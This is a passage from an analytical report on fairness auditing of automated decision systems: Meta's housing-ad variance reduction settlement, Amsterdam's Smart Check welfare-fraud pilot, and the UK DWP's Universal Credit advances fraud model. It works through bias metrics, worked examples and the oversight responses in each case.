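Every ad also counts equally towards coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore leave its largest campaigns uncorrected and still meet the targets. To estimate how much that could matter, the researchers used about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes data on spending and impressions. The 81.0% target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were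 chosen at random.

The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this, and housing campaigns may vary less in size than political ones. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would remove the opportunity. The reviewer could also check for it by comparing the sizes of ads that met the limit and ads that didn't.

The terms also allow levelling down, making groups equal by reducing what the better-served group gets. Suppose an ad has 6,000 impressions among men and 4,000 among women, with eligible ratios of 0.5. If Meta cut the men's total to 4,000, the variance would fall from 10% to zero, but women would get no more impressions than before. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies rules meant to increase fairness that leave some groups significantly worse off. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that an ad receive at least as many impressions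 with the VRS as without it.

The variance formula has a further weakness when a group is small. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 0.1 and see none of an ad's impressions, the variance can be exactly 10%:

½ × (|0.1 − 0| + |0.9 − 1.0|) = 0.1

That ad would pass the 10% limit even though no Black user saw it. Even when two groups are the same size, a variance of 10% gives one group 40% of the impressions and the other 60%. The selection-rate ratio is then 0.67, well below the usual warning line of 0.8. Dividing each group's delivery ratio by its eligible ratio and setting a limit on the result would catch both cases.

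### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method to see whether the extra cost was avoidable. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. They repeated this 36 times with the same six ads. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group and cost less per person.

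This is good evidence that a correction can be cheaper than the VRS, but weaker evidence that splitting the budget makes delivery equal, because equal spending doesn't guarantee equal impressions. The researchers acknowledge this, but they report no variance figures for the split campaigns.

Splitting a budget among separate campaigns by race would also be difficult for real housing ads. Advertisers usually don't know the race of the people they want to reach, and the settlement barred housing ads from using targeting options that described race or sex. The researchers propose that Meta split the budget itself, using the same race estimates as the VRS. But the VRS uses those estimates only as totals for each ad. To run separate campaigns, Meta would have to assign each user to a racial group and use that assignment to decide which ads to show them.

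A central part of Meta's case for its design was that it could work without access to any individual's race or gender. Timmaraju and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because it can cope with measurements that are delayed, aggregated and noisy. Imana and colleagues doubt that the privacy protection for race achieves much, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can estimate their race with the public BISG method. That is a reasonable criticism of the noise, but it doesn't settle whether Meta should sort its users by estimated race, which many of them might object to even if the ads became cheaper.

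Meta could also change how it chooses these ads in the first place. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, published by the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that platforms should ask people what they want from ads for economic opportunities and act on the answers, instead of relying on their own judgements of relevance. Imana and colleagues similarly suggest letting users turn off personalised ranking for housing, job and credit ads. That would remove one source of the skew, although advertisers might get fewer responses for their money.

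### After the settlement's term ended

The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. The reviews, Meta's duty to run the VRS, and the court's power to enforce the targets were to last only until then. So was the Justice Department's promise not to sue Meta under the Fair Housing Act over the same allegations.

It is unclear whether Meta has kept the VRS running. The latest published results appear to be for May to August 2024, in the report that Guidehouse updated that December, although the settlement called for reviews of five more periods. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025) was last updated on January 24, 2025. The public results cover 20 months, less than half the time Meta had to meet the targets.

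The federal government seems unlikely to press Meta to continue. Mark and Meckler (2025), in *Discrimination cases unravel as Trump scraps core civil rights tenet*, reported that the administration was dismissing cases and unwinding settlements based on disparate impact. Meta could still have chosen to keep the system. A copy of its help page saved by the tracking site ConductAtlas (2026) shows that housing was still a special ad category in late August, two months after the term ended. But Meta was already identifying housing ads under its 2019 settlement, before the VRS existed, so the category alone doesn't show that Meta still uses the correction.

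An outsider could find out by repeating the paired test. Three pairs of the hair-product ad were enough to show a difference of at least 16 percentage points in the share of impressions going to Black users. The six ads cost $20 each, or $120 in total.

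## Amsterdam's welfare screening pilot, stopped after its own bias tests

Amsterdam's city government piloted Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which ones needed further investigation. The city tested the model for bias before and during the live pilot, and then shut it down.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government resigned in 2021 after officials using an algorithm's risk profiles had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and show less bias than its caseworkers. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

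### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to leave out stand-ins for them, such as postal codes.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input. It builds the curves from many small decision trees, each of which looks at one input and corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. To score an applicant, the model reads one number off each curve and adds them up:

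ln(score / (1 − score)) = baseline + f₁(assets) + f₂(earlier benefits) + f₃(addresses) + …

Suppose an applicant's baseline is −0.2, her assets add 0.5, her earlier benefits add 0.3, her addresses subtract 0.1, and the other inputs add nothing. The total is 0.5, which converts to a score of 0.62. The city flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, so it would flag her, and a caseworker could see that her assets raised her score the most.

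According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for the system, an enforcement officer first checked whether an application flagged by the model needed investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated, and an employee of another department made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the fullest technical account, points out two weaknesses in that data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement.

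### Why the city counted wrongly flagged people

Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and payments could be delayed in the meantime. More than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a general guide for its developers, distinguishes models that trigger help, where the main worry is people the model misses, from models that trigger something harmful, where it is people the model wrongly selects.

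Different ways of counting those people can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
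| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by every measure except the third, which showed that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the third, which it considered mainly a measure of the model's efficiency.

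The chosen measure is more practical for a live pilot because it requires only the outcomes of flagged cases and the size of each group. The fourth measure also requires the city to know how many people it never investigated had done nothing wrong.

Its drawback is that it depends on how many people in a group have made errors. If p is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, then

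false positive share = (1 − p) × chance that a blameless applicant gets a flag

The figures above imply that p was about 47% for Dutch nationals and 60% for others, based on investigators' labels. If the city had brought both groups' false positive shares to 15%, its measure would have shown no gap, even though a blameless Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance.

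### The first test and the correction

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model.

| Process | Who was more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
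| First version of the model | Non-Dutch nationals (30% more often), people with non-Western nationality (almost twice as often), men (14% more often) |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference by nationality; the gap for men remained |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (22% more often) and Dutch nationals |

The city tried to correct the nationality bias through reweighting, a form of the reweighing that Alcarva tried on loan applications. It gave more weight to past cases in which Western applicants had problems or non-Western applicants had none, and less weight to the opposite cases. The table shows one standard way to set such weights, using 1,000 invented cases.

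| Past cases | Actual number | Number if nationality and outcome were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

Each weight is the third column divided by the second. In the weighted data, 51% of each group is worth investigating, so inputs that only suggest a person's nationality do not improve the model's predictions.

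Reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure, and the reweighted model appeared about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially. Full-time parents who needed no investigation had already been more likely than other applicants to be flagged. The city had not looked at that gap, which also grew substantially after reweighting.

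Smart Check never received an applicant's nationality, so reweighting could only change how it treated its 15 inputs. That could close the gap for new applicants only if those inputs were related to nationality, and to real errors, in the same way as in the old cases.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists April to July.

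The city had promised that the model would reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly increased them. A flagged application was about as likely to deserve investigation as one picked by a caseworker. The bias by nationality and gender had also reversed.

Accounts differ on how directly the city compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register supports the second account, since it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them. The city therefore probably compared the model with caseworkers' earlier results, and any change in who was applying would have affected the comparison.

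Shadow running would have avoided that problem, because caseworkers would have kept screening every application. But to learn whether the model's extra flags were right, someone would still have had to investigate a sample of people whom no caseworker suspected.

### What 1,600 applications can show

A pilot of this size is a fairly weak bias monitor. Women were wrongly flagged at a 22% higher rate than men, but whether that difference could be chance depends on how common wrongful flags were. The table assumes 800 men and 800 women.

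| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (4%) | 39 (4.9%) | 0.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 80 (10%) | 98 (12.2%) | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 160 (20%) | 195 (24.4%) | 4.4 points | 4.1 points |

Only the last gap is larger than its margin of error. In the middle row, the data would be consistent with women being wrongly flagged anywhere from 7% less often than men to 62% more often. The gap becomes statistically significant once the model wrongly flags about 18% of men. The model may have reached that rate, because it flagged too many people. But if the groups were less equal in size than assumed here, the city would have needed more applications to detect the gap.

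Comparing more groups, like testing every week, raises the chance of a false alarm. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for eight ways of dividing applicants by gender, nationality, age and parenthood, so even a fair model could have failed one of these comparisons by chance.

The evidence has other limits. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests for city staff to run, and the staff returned the totals. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports judged the results essentially the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered them. Amsterdam could at least compare applicants by nationality and gender, while missing data on claimants limits similar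 checks in Britain.

### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established the cause. The most obvious change between training and pilot was the share of applications that deserved investigation. Suppose it was 50% in the training data and 7% in the pilot, and that the inputs were otherwise just as informative. The real odds that an applicant deserved investigation would then be

real odds = score / (1 − score) × (0.07 / 0.93)

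The applicant with a score of 0.62 would have about an 11% chance of deserving investigation. To flag only applicants with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 instead of 0.56. This fits Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that the cut-off was too low, which probably explains much of the increase in investigations. The city could have fixed this problem by raising the cut-off.

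The same change doesn't explain the reversal by nationality. In the earlier example, both groups had a false positive share of 15%, but blameless Dutch applicants had a 28% chance of being flagged and blameless non-Dutch applicants had a 37% chance. If those chances stayed the same while only 10% of each group deserved investigation, the false positive shares would rise to about 25% for Dutch applicants and 33% for non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot, however, Dutch applicants had the higher share.

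Drift could still be responsible if the applicants had changed. More than a year separated the test applications from the pilot. For example, if Dutch applicants in 2023 had moved house more often than those in the old data, a model that treated several addresses as suspicious would have flagged more of them. *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, a separate analysis on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, shows how much the age of cases can matter. When its researchers mixed old and new cases in the test data, the average distance between groups' false positive rates, measured as a ratio, fell from 0.40 to 0.16, with no change in the model's performance. The original bias figure had therefore come partly from how they divided the data.

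Small samples in either test could explain some of the reversal. The near-equality after reweighting was an estimate, so the model may never have treated the groups as equally as the test suggested. Several gaps reversed at once, which makes pure chance less likely, but only slightly, because the Dutch and Western nationality groups include many of the same people.

The third possibility is that the labels were biased. Smart Check learned from investigators' past decisions, and if they had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the model would have learned to do the same. Biased labels can also distort the bias test. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants from groups of equal size, and 50 of those flagged in each group have a real problem. If investigators record 50 problems among the Dutch applicants and 60 among the others, the city will count 50 wrongful flags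 against 40. The model will appear biased against Dutch applicants because investigators wrongly found fault with ten non-Dutch applicants.

Such labelling could also explain why caseworkers' records showed more wrongful flags for Dutch nationals. It can't easily explain why the first test showed the opposite, unless staff judged cases differently when an applicant's benefits were at stake. The handbook tells developers to use a measure based on errors only if they trust their labels, and to look for another approach if they don't. The city had reason to distrust its labels, given what it had admitted about them.

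The low cut-off is the best-supported explanation for the extra investigations. Drift and chance are both plausible explanations for the reversal, and the pilot's data can't distinguish between them. The labels may also have been wrong, so the pilot is much stronger evidence that the correction failed to carry over than that the model had become biased against Dutch people.

### Stopping the pilot

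Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing. If the pilot lasted three months, testing at the same pace for that long would have brought in some 6,400 more applications. That is roughly the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap between men and women in the middle row of the table of wrongful flags. The extra testing would also have produced about 700 more wrongful flags.

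In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

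If men were wrongly flagged at 0.82 times the rate for women, the ratio is just above the usual warning line of 0.8, so "enormous" is too strong a word for the gap, although that line was meant for selection rates. The handbook recommends deciding beforehand how large a gap should trigger which action, but published accounts of the pilot mention no such limit. The alderman could have justified stopping the pilot without the bias result, because the model failed at its main purpose when it sent more people to investigators without raising the share found to have problems.

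The decision returned screening to caseworkers, whose own bias the city had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called it "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

The city also planned a more useful test. In Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affected enforcement. Random checks reveal errors among people whom nobody would otherwise have examined, but they take time. If 5% of people have made an error, 400 checks will find only about 20. Investigators' judgements could also still be biased. Complaints are no substitute for the checks, since the same letter reports only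 four since 2020 with "discrimination" in the description of their subject.

### Whether the city should have tried

Supporters can fairly say that the checks on Smart Check worked. The city found bias in the first version before it affected anyone, tested the corrected version on live applications and ended the pilot within months when the results were bad. It also opened its code to journalists. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and argues that progress requires trial and error.

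The people harmed by those errors had not agreed to the trial. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. By that estimate, the pilot would have included about 48 fraudulent applications. The council's comparison is somewhat too narrow, because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes that could leave people in debt, but a city could help people correct mistakes without treating them as suspects.

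Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that no amount of correction could make the system fair. Even if reweighting helped migrants on average, he argued, the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The results for parents partly support him, since the correction made the model less fair to them, a group the city wasn't checking. There are always more subgroups than a pilot can test. But caseworkers can be biased against the same subgroups, so this is a better argument against claiming that a model is fair than for preferring caseworkers to a model.

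De Zwart also questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. A better bias test would not resolve that objection. According to openresearch.amsterdam, an outside researcher who followed the project raised the same objection along with a practical one. Early in November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. The pilot's results support his point about benefit.

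The disagreement has continued in national politics. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government algorithms, would allow risk profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants a ban on government use of such algorithms and says public bodies should stop now, without waiting for a law (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Harry Bodaar, the Amsterdam policy adviser who worked on Smart Check, said the city would not use AI again to evaluate welfare applicants.

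De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That model would need bias tests too, mainly to check which eligible people it overlooked. If it wrongly selected someone, the city would send them an unnecessary letter rather than investigate them.

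## Britain's fraud model for benefit advances

Amsterdam ended its pilot after the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has measured much larger gaps in a fraud model it uses nationwide, and has kept the model running.

The model scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people with little or no income. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment, and in the meantime they can borrow up to the amount they expect to receive. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025.

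DWP used to interview every applicant in person before paying an advance. After DWP opened online applications, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP introduced the model and several other controls in response.

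### How a request reaches a member of staff

The model learned from the outcomes of past requests. It uses the details of a claim to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent, and sends high-risk requests to a member of staff, who reviews the evidence and approves or refuses the advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, omits the model's design, its training data and the number of people it refers, details that DWP believes could help fraudsters.

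Staff don't see the risk score or learn that the model made the referral. DWP also sends them a random sample of requests the model rated low-risk. The sample stops staff from assuming that every file is suspicious and reveals some of the fraud the model misses.

### Two ratios for each group

DWP's fairness analysis compares each group with the largest group in its category:

referral ratio = share of the group's requests referred / share of the largest group's requests referred

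correct-referral ratio = share of the group's referrals that staff refuse / share of the largest group's referrals that staff refuse

DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25. If both ratios are above 1, or both are below 1, DWP counts the result as good. It reasons that the model refers a group more often because more of that group's requests are fraudulent.

In December 2024, DWP released a February 2024 analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP first published detailed results in July 2025, in the fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances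 Model* (2025). The table gives the assessment's two ratios for the year to March 2025, with an estimate of how often the model wrongly refers people.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Wrongful-referral ratio (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
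| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The last column uses Amsterdam's measure, the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. If q is the share of the comparison group's referrals that staff refuse, then

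wrongful-referral ratio = referral ratio × (1 − correct-referral ratio × q) / (1 − q)

DWP doesn't publish q, so the table assumes 10%. For non-UK nationals and people aged 55 to 65, the result can't fall below the referral ratio, whatever q is.

The model failed most clearly for people aged 55 to 65. It referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, yet staff refused a much smaller share of those referrals. DWP conceded that for these older groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

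The nationality result is harder to interpret. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, so the model may have found more fraud among requests made in non-UK nationals' names. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so such requests don't show that non-UK nationals commit more fraud. As with COMPAS, honest non-UK nationals can face many more checks than honest UK nationals even when referrals are equally reliable for both groups.

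DWP's consistency test also passes results that deserve more attention. DWP judged the result for couples good because both ratios are below 1. But if one in ten referrals of single people is correct, only about one in 40 referrals of couples is, and a well-targeted model would refer far fewer couples. The result for applicants under 25 also passed, although they were probably about 1.6 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to be wrongly referred.

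### What the ratios reveal about scale

DWP withholds the number of referrals, but its own figures imply an upper limit. Claimants aged 66 and over were 49.24 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44. The older group made up only 0.1% of the data, so DWP rightly warns against reading much into its result. But no group's referral rate can exceed 100%, so the rate for people aged 35 to 44 can't have exceeded 100% divided by 49.24, or about 2%. Applying the other age ratios gives an overall rate below 4%, whatever the mix of ages.

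The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. It therefore refers fewer than 40,000 a year. Staff refused about 7,000 referred requests over three years, or roughly 2,300 a year. If the model refers 23,000 people a year, for example, one referral in ten is correct and more than 20,000 people are checked unnecessarily.

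The figures also imply an upper limit on how much fraud the model catches. DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random control sample. If that sample represents all requests, the model catches less than 2.9 × 4%, or about 12%, of the fraud that staff would recognise. DWP writes that it combines high-risk and low-risk requests in the sample "in equal proportions". That can't mean the sample is half high-risk and half low-risk with no weighting, because the ratio could then never exceed 2.

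### The characteristics DWP could not test

Age was the only characteristic protected by the Equality Act 2010 that DWP believed it could measure. Universal Credit claimants are asked optional questions about ethnicity and other characteristics, and DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of the people concerned have responded. Fewer than 70% of those the model referred had answered, so DWP couldn't measure gaps by race, sex, religion or disability, or for combinations such as older migrants.

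The threshold has a sound purpose, since missing labels can distort a measured gap, as they did for the lender with incomplete records. But a lack of usable data isn't evidence of equal treatment. Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems "untestable for discrimination". DWP could ask a random sample of referred and unreferred claimants again and follow up those who don't reply. This would cost far less than persuading every claimant to answer.

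DWP reasonably declines to treat its figures on couples and illness as measures of marriage or disability. But the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality, so the gap for non-UK nationals matters more legally than DWP suggests when it states that nationality is not a protected characteristic.

### Does a human decision make the gap acceptable?

DWP's main reason for keeping the model is that a person always makes the decision. It also says that the checks cause little delay and that targeting them bothers fewer people than checking everyone. It concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that continued use was "reasonable and proportionate".

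Human review protects honest applicants from losing an advance solely because of a score, but they still have to go through the check before staff approve the request. Even if staff never made a mistake, non-UK nationals would still be referred 2.27 times as often.

The burden appears modest for most people. Advances that staff approved after a referral had a median delay of one day, compared with same-day payment for those that no fraud control had flagged. That is much less intrusive than an Amsterdam investigation, which could involve a home visit. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and even one day matters to someone who can't pay for food. DWP didn't publish delays by age or nationality.

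Staff can also refuse honest applicants by mistake, and DWP's analysis can't detect those mistakes because it counts every refusal as a correct referral. If staff wrongly refused non-UK nationals more often, the model's referrals of them would look more accurate than they were. Biased labels could have caused the same distortion in Amsterdam. Hiding the risk score from staff doesn't prevent this, because they can still see the applicant's details. Applicants can appeal or make another request, but DWP would learn more by having a second official decide a sample of the refused cases without knowing the first decision.

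The case for accepting unequal referrals also depends on how much fraud the model stops. In its fairness assessment, DWP says the model contributed to a fall of more than half in advances fraud. But in December 2025 DWP's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. He credited DWP's wider controls with preventing much more. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* puts the saving at £4.4 million since May 2022. DWP hasn't disclosed what the model cost.

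Random checks are a useful comparison because they would refer every group at the same rate. If the model is 2.9 times as effective, the same number of random checks would lead to about 800 refusals a year instead of 2,300. At roughly £630 saved per refusal, the model saves about £1 million a year more than random checks would, before counting its running costs and any deterrent effect. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the small savings raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. DWP's figures support her concern, but they don't show how much unequal checking £1 million would justify.

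### Repeated warnings and no required response

DWP had evidence of disparities long before it promised to act. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* reports that the department had assessed the model several times since at least July 2023. By mid-2024 it was running weekly fairness analyses, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Yet the Public Law Project complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the annual report stated only that the results did "not present any immediate concerns".

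The department responded in 2025 by promising to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. Its register entry that December went further, stating that DWP retrains the model if a fairness assessment "identifies statistical disparities". This is the closest thing to a rule, but it doesn't set a deadline or specify how large a disparity must be to trigger retraining or what happens if retraining fails. DWP uses the 0.80 and 1.25 limits to decide when to call a gap notable, but crossing them doesn't require anyone to act.

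Equality law leaves similar room for judgement. Public bodies must have "due regard" to equality, meaning they must properly consider how their decisions affect different groups. The duty doesn't specify how large a referral gap DWP may accept. A court could still find a practice discriminatory, but someone would have to bring a case, and applicants don't learn that the model referred them.

Outside scrutiny has mainly made DWP disclose more. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that the Public Accounts Committee had repeatedly raised concerns about delays to legitimate claims and asked to see the fairness results, "in confidence if necessary". In early 2025 the committee concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department then agreed to publish its analysis. The Public Law Project's *DWP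 needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* called this a step in the right direction but not enough.

The National Audit Office has warned that such tools could unfairly target some claimants, but it has also called DWP's wider use of data analytics innovative. Its *Report on Accounts* (2026), published in July, doesn't discuss the model. The committee and the auditors can question officials and recommend changes, but neither can order DWP to change a model or switch it off.

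### The position in 2026

In April 2026, Trendall reported that DWP would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. Schofield wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on July 10, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on September 3. To establish that retraining had fixed the disparities, DWP would need to recalculate both ratios on new requests and show that older applicants and non-UK nationals faced fewer unnecessary checks, because better fraud detection alone wouldn't be enough evidence.

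The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, also closed an inquiry that summer, after examining confidential information and visiting DWP. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was satisfied with the safeguards, partly because the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor. Leaving out nationality is weak reassurance on its own, since Smart Check didn't use it either and its first version still flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. DWP's published ratio covers all non-UK nationals, so the figure for EU citizens could be lower, but neither body has published it.

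In October, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims its models had referred for investigation each year, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that DWP doesn't use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". DWP may not count a check on an advance as a fraud investigation, but its register describes the model as a tool for finding requests at high risk of fraud.

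DWP is now testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 19, 2026). Researchers have warned that the new model could disadvantage some claimants, and DWP has again replied that staff will make every decision.
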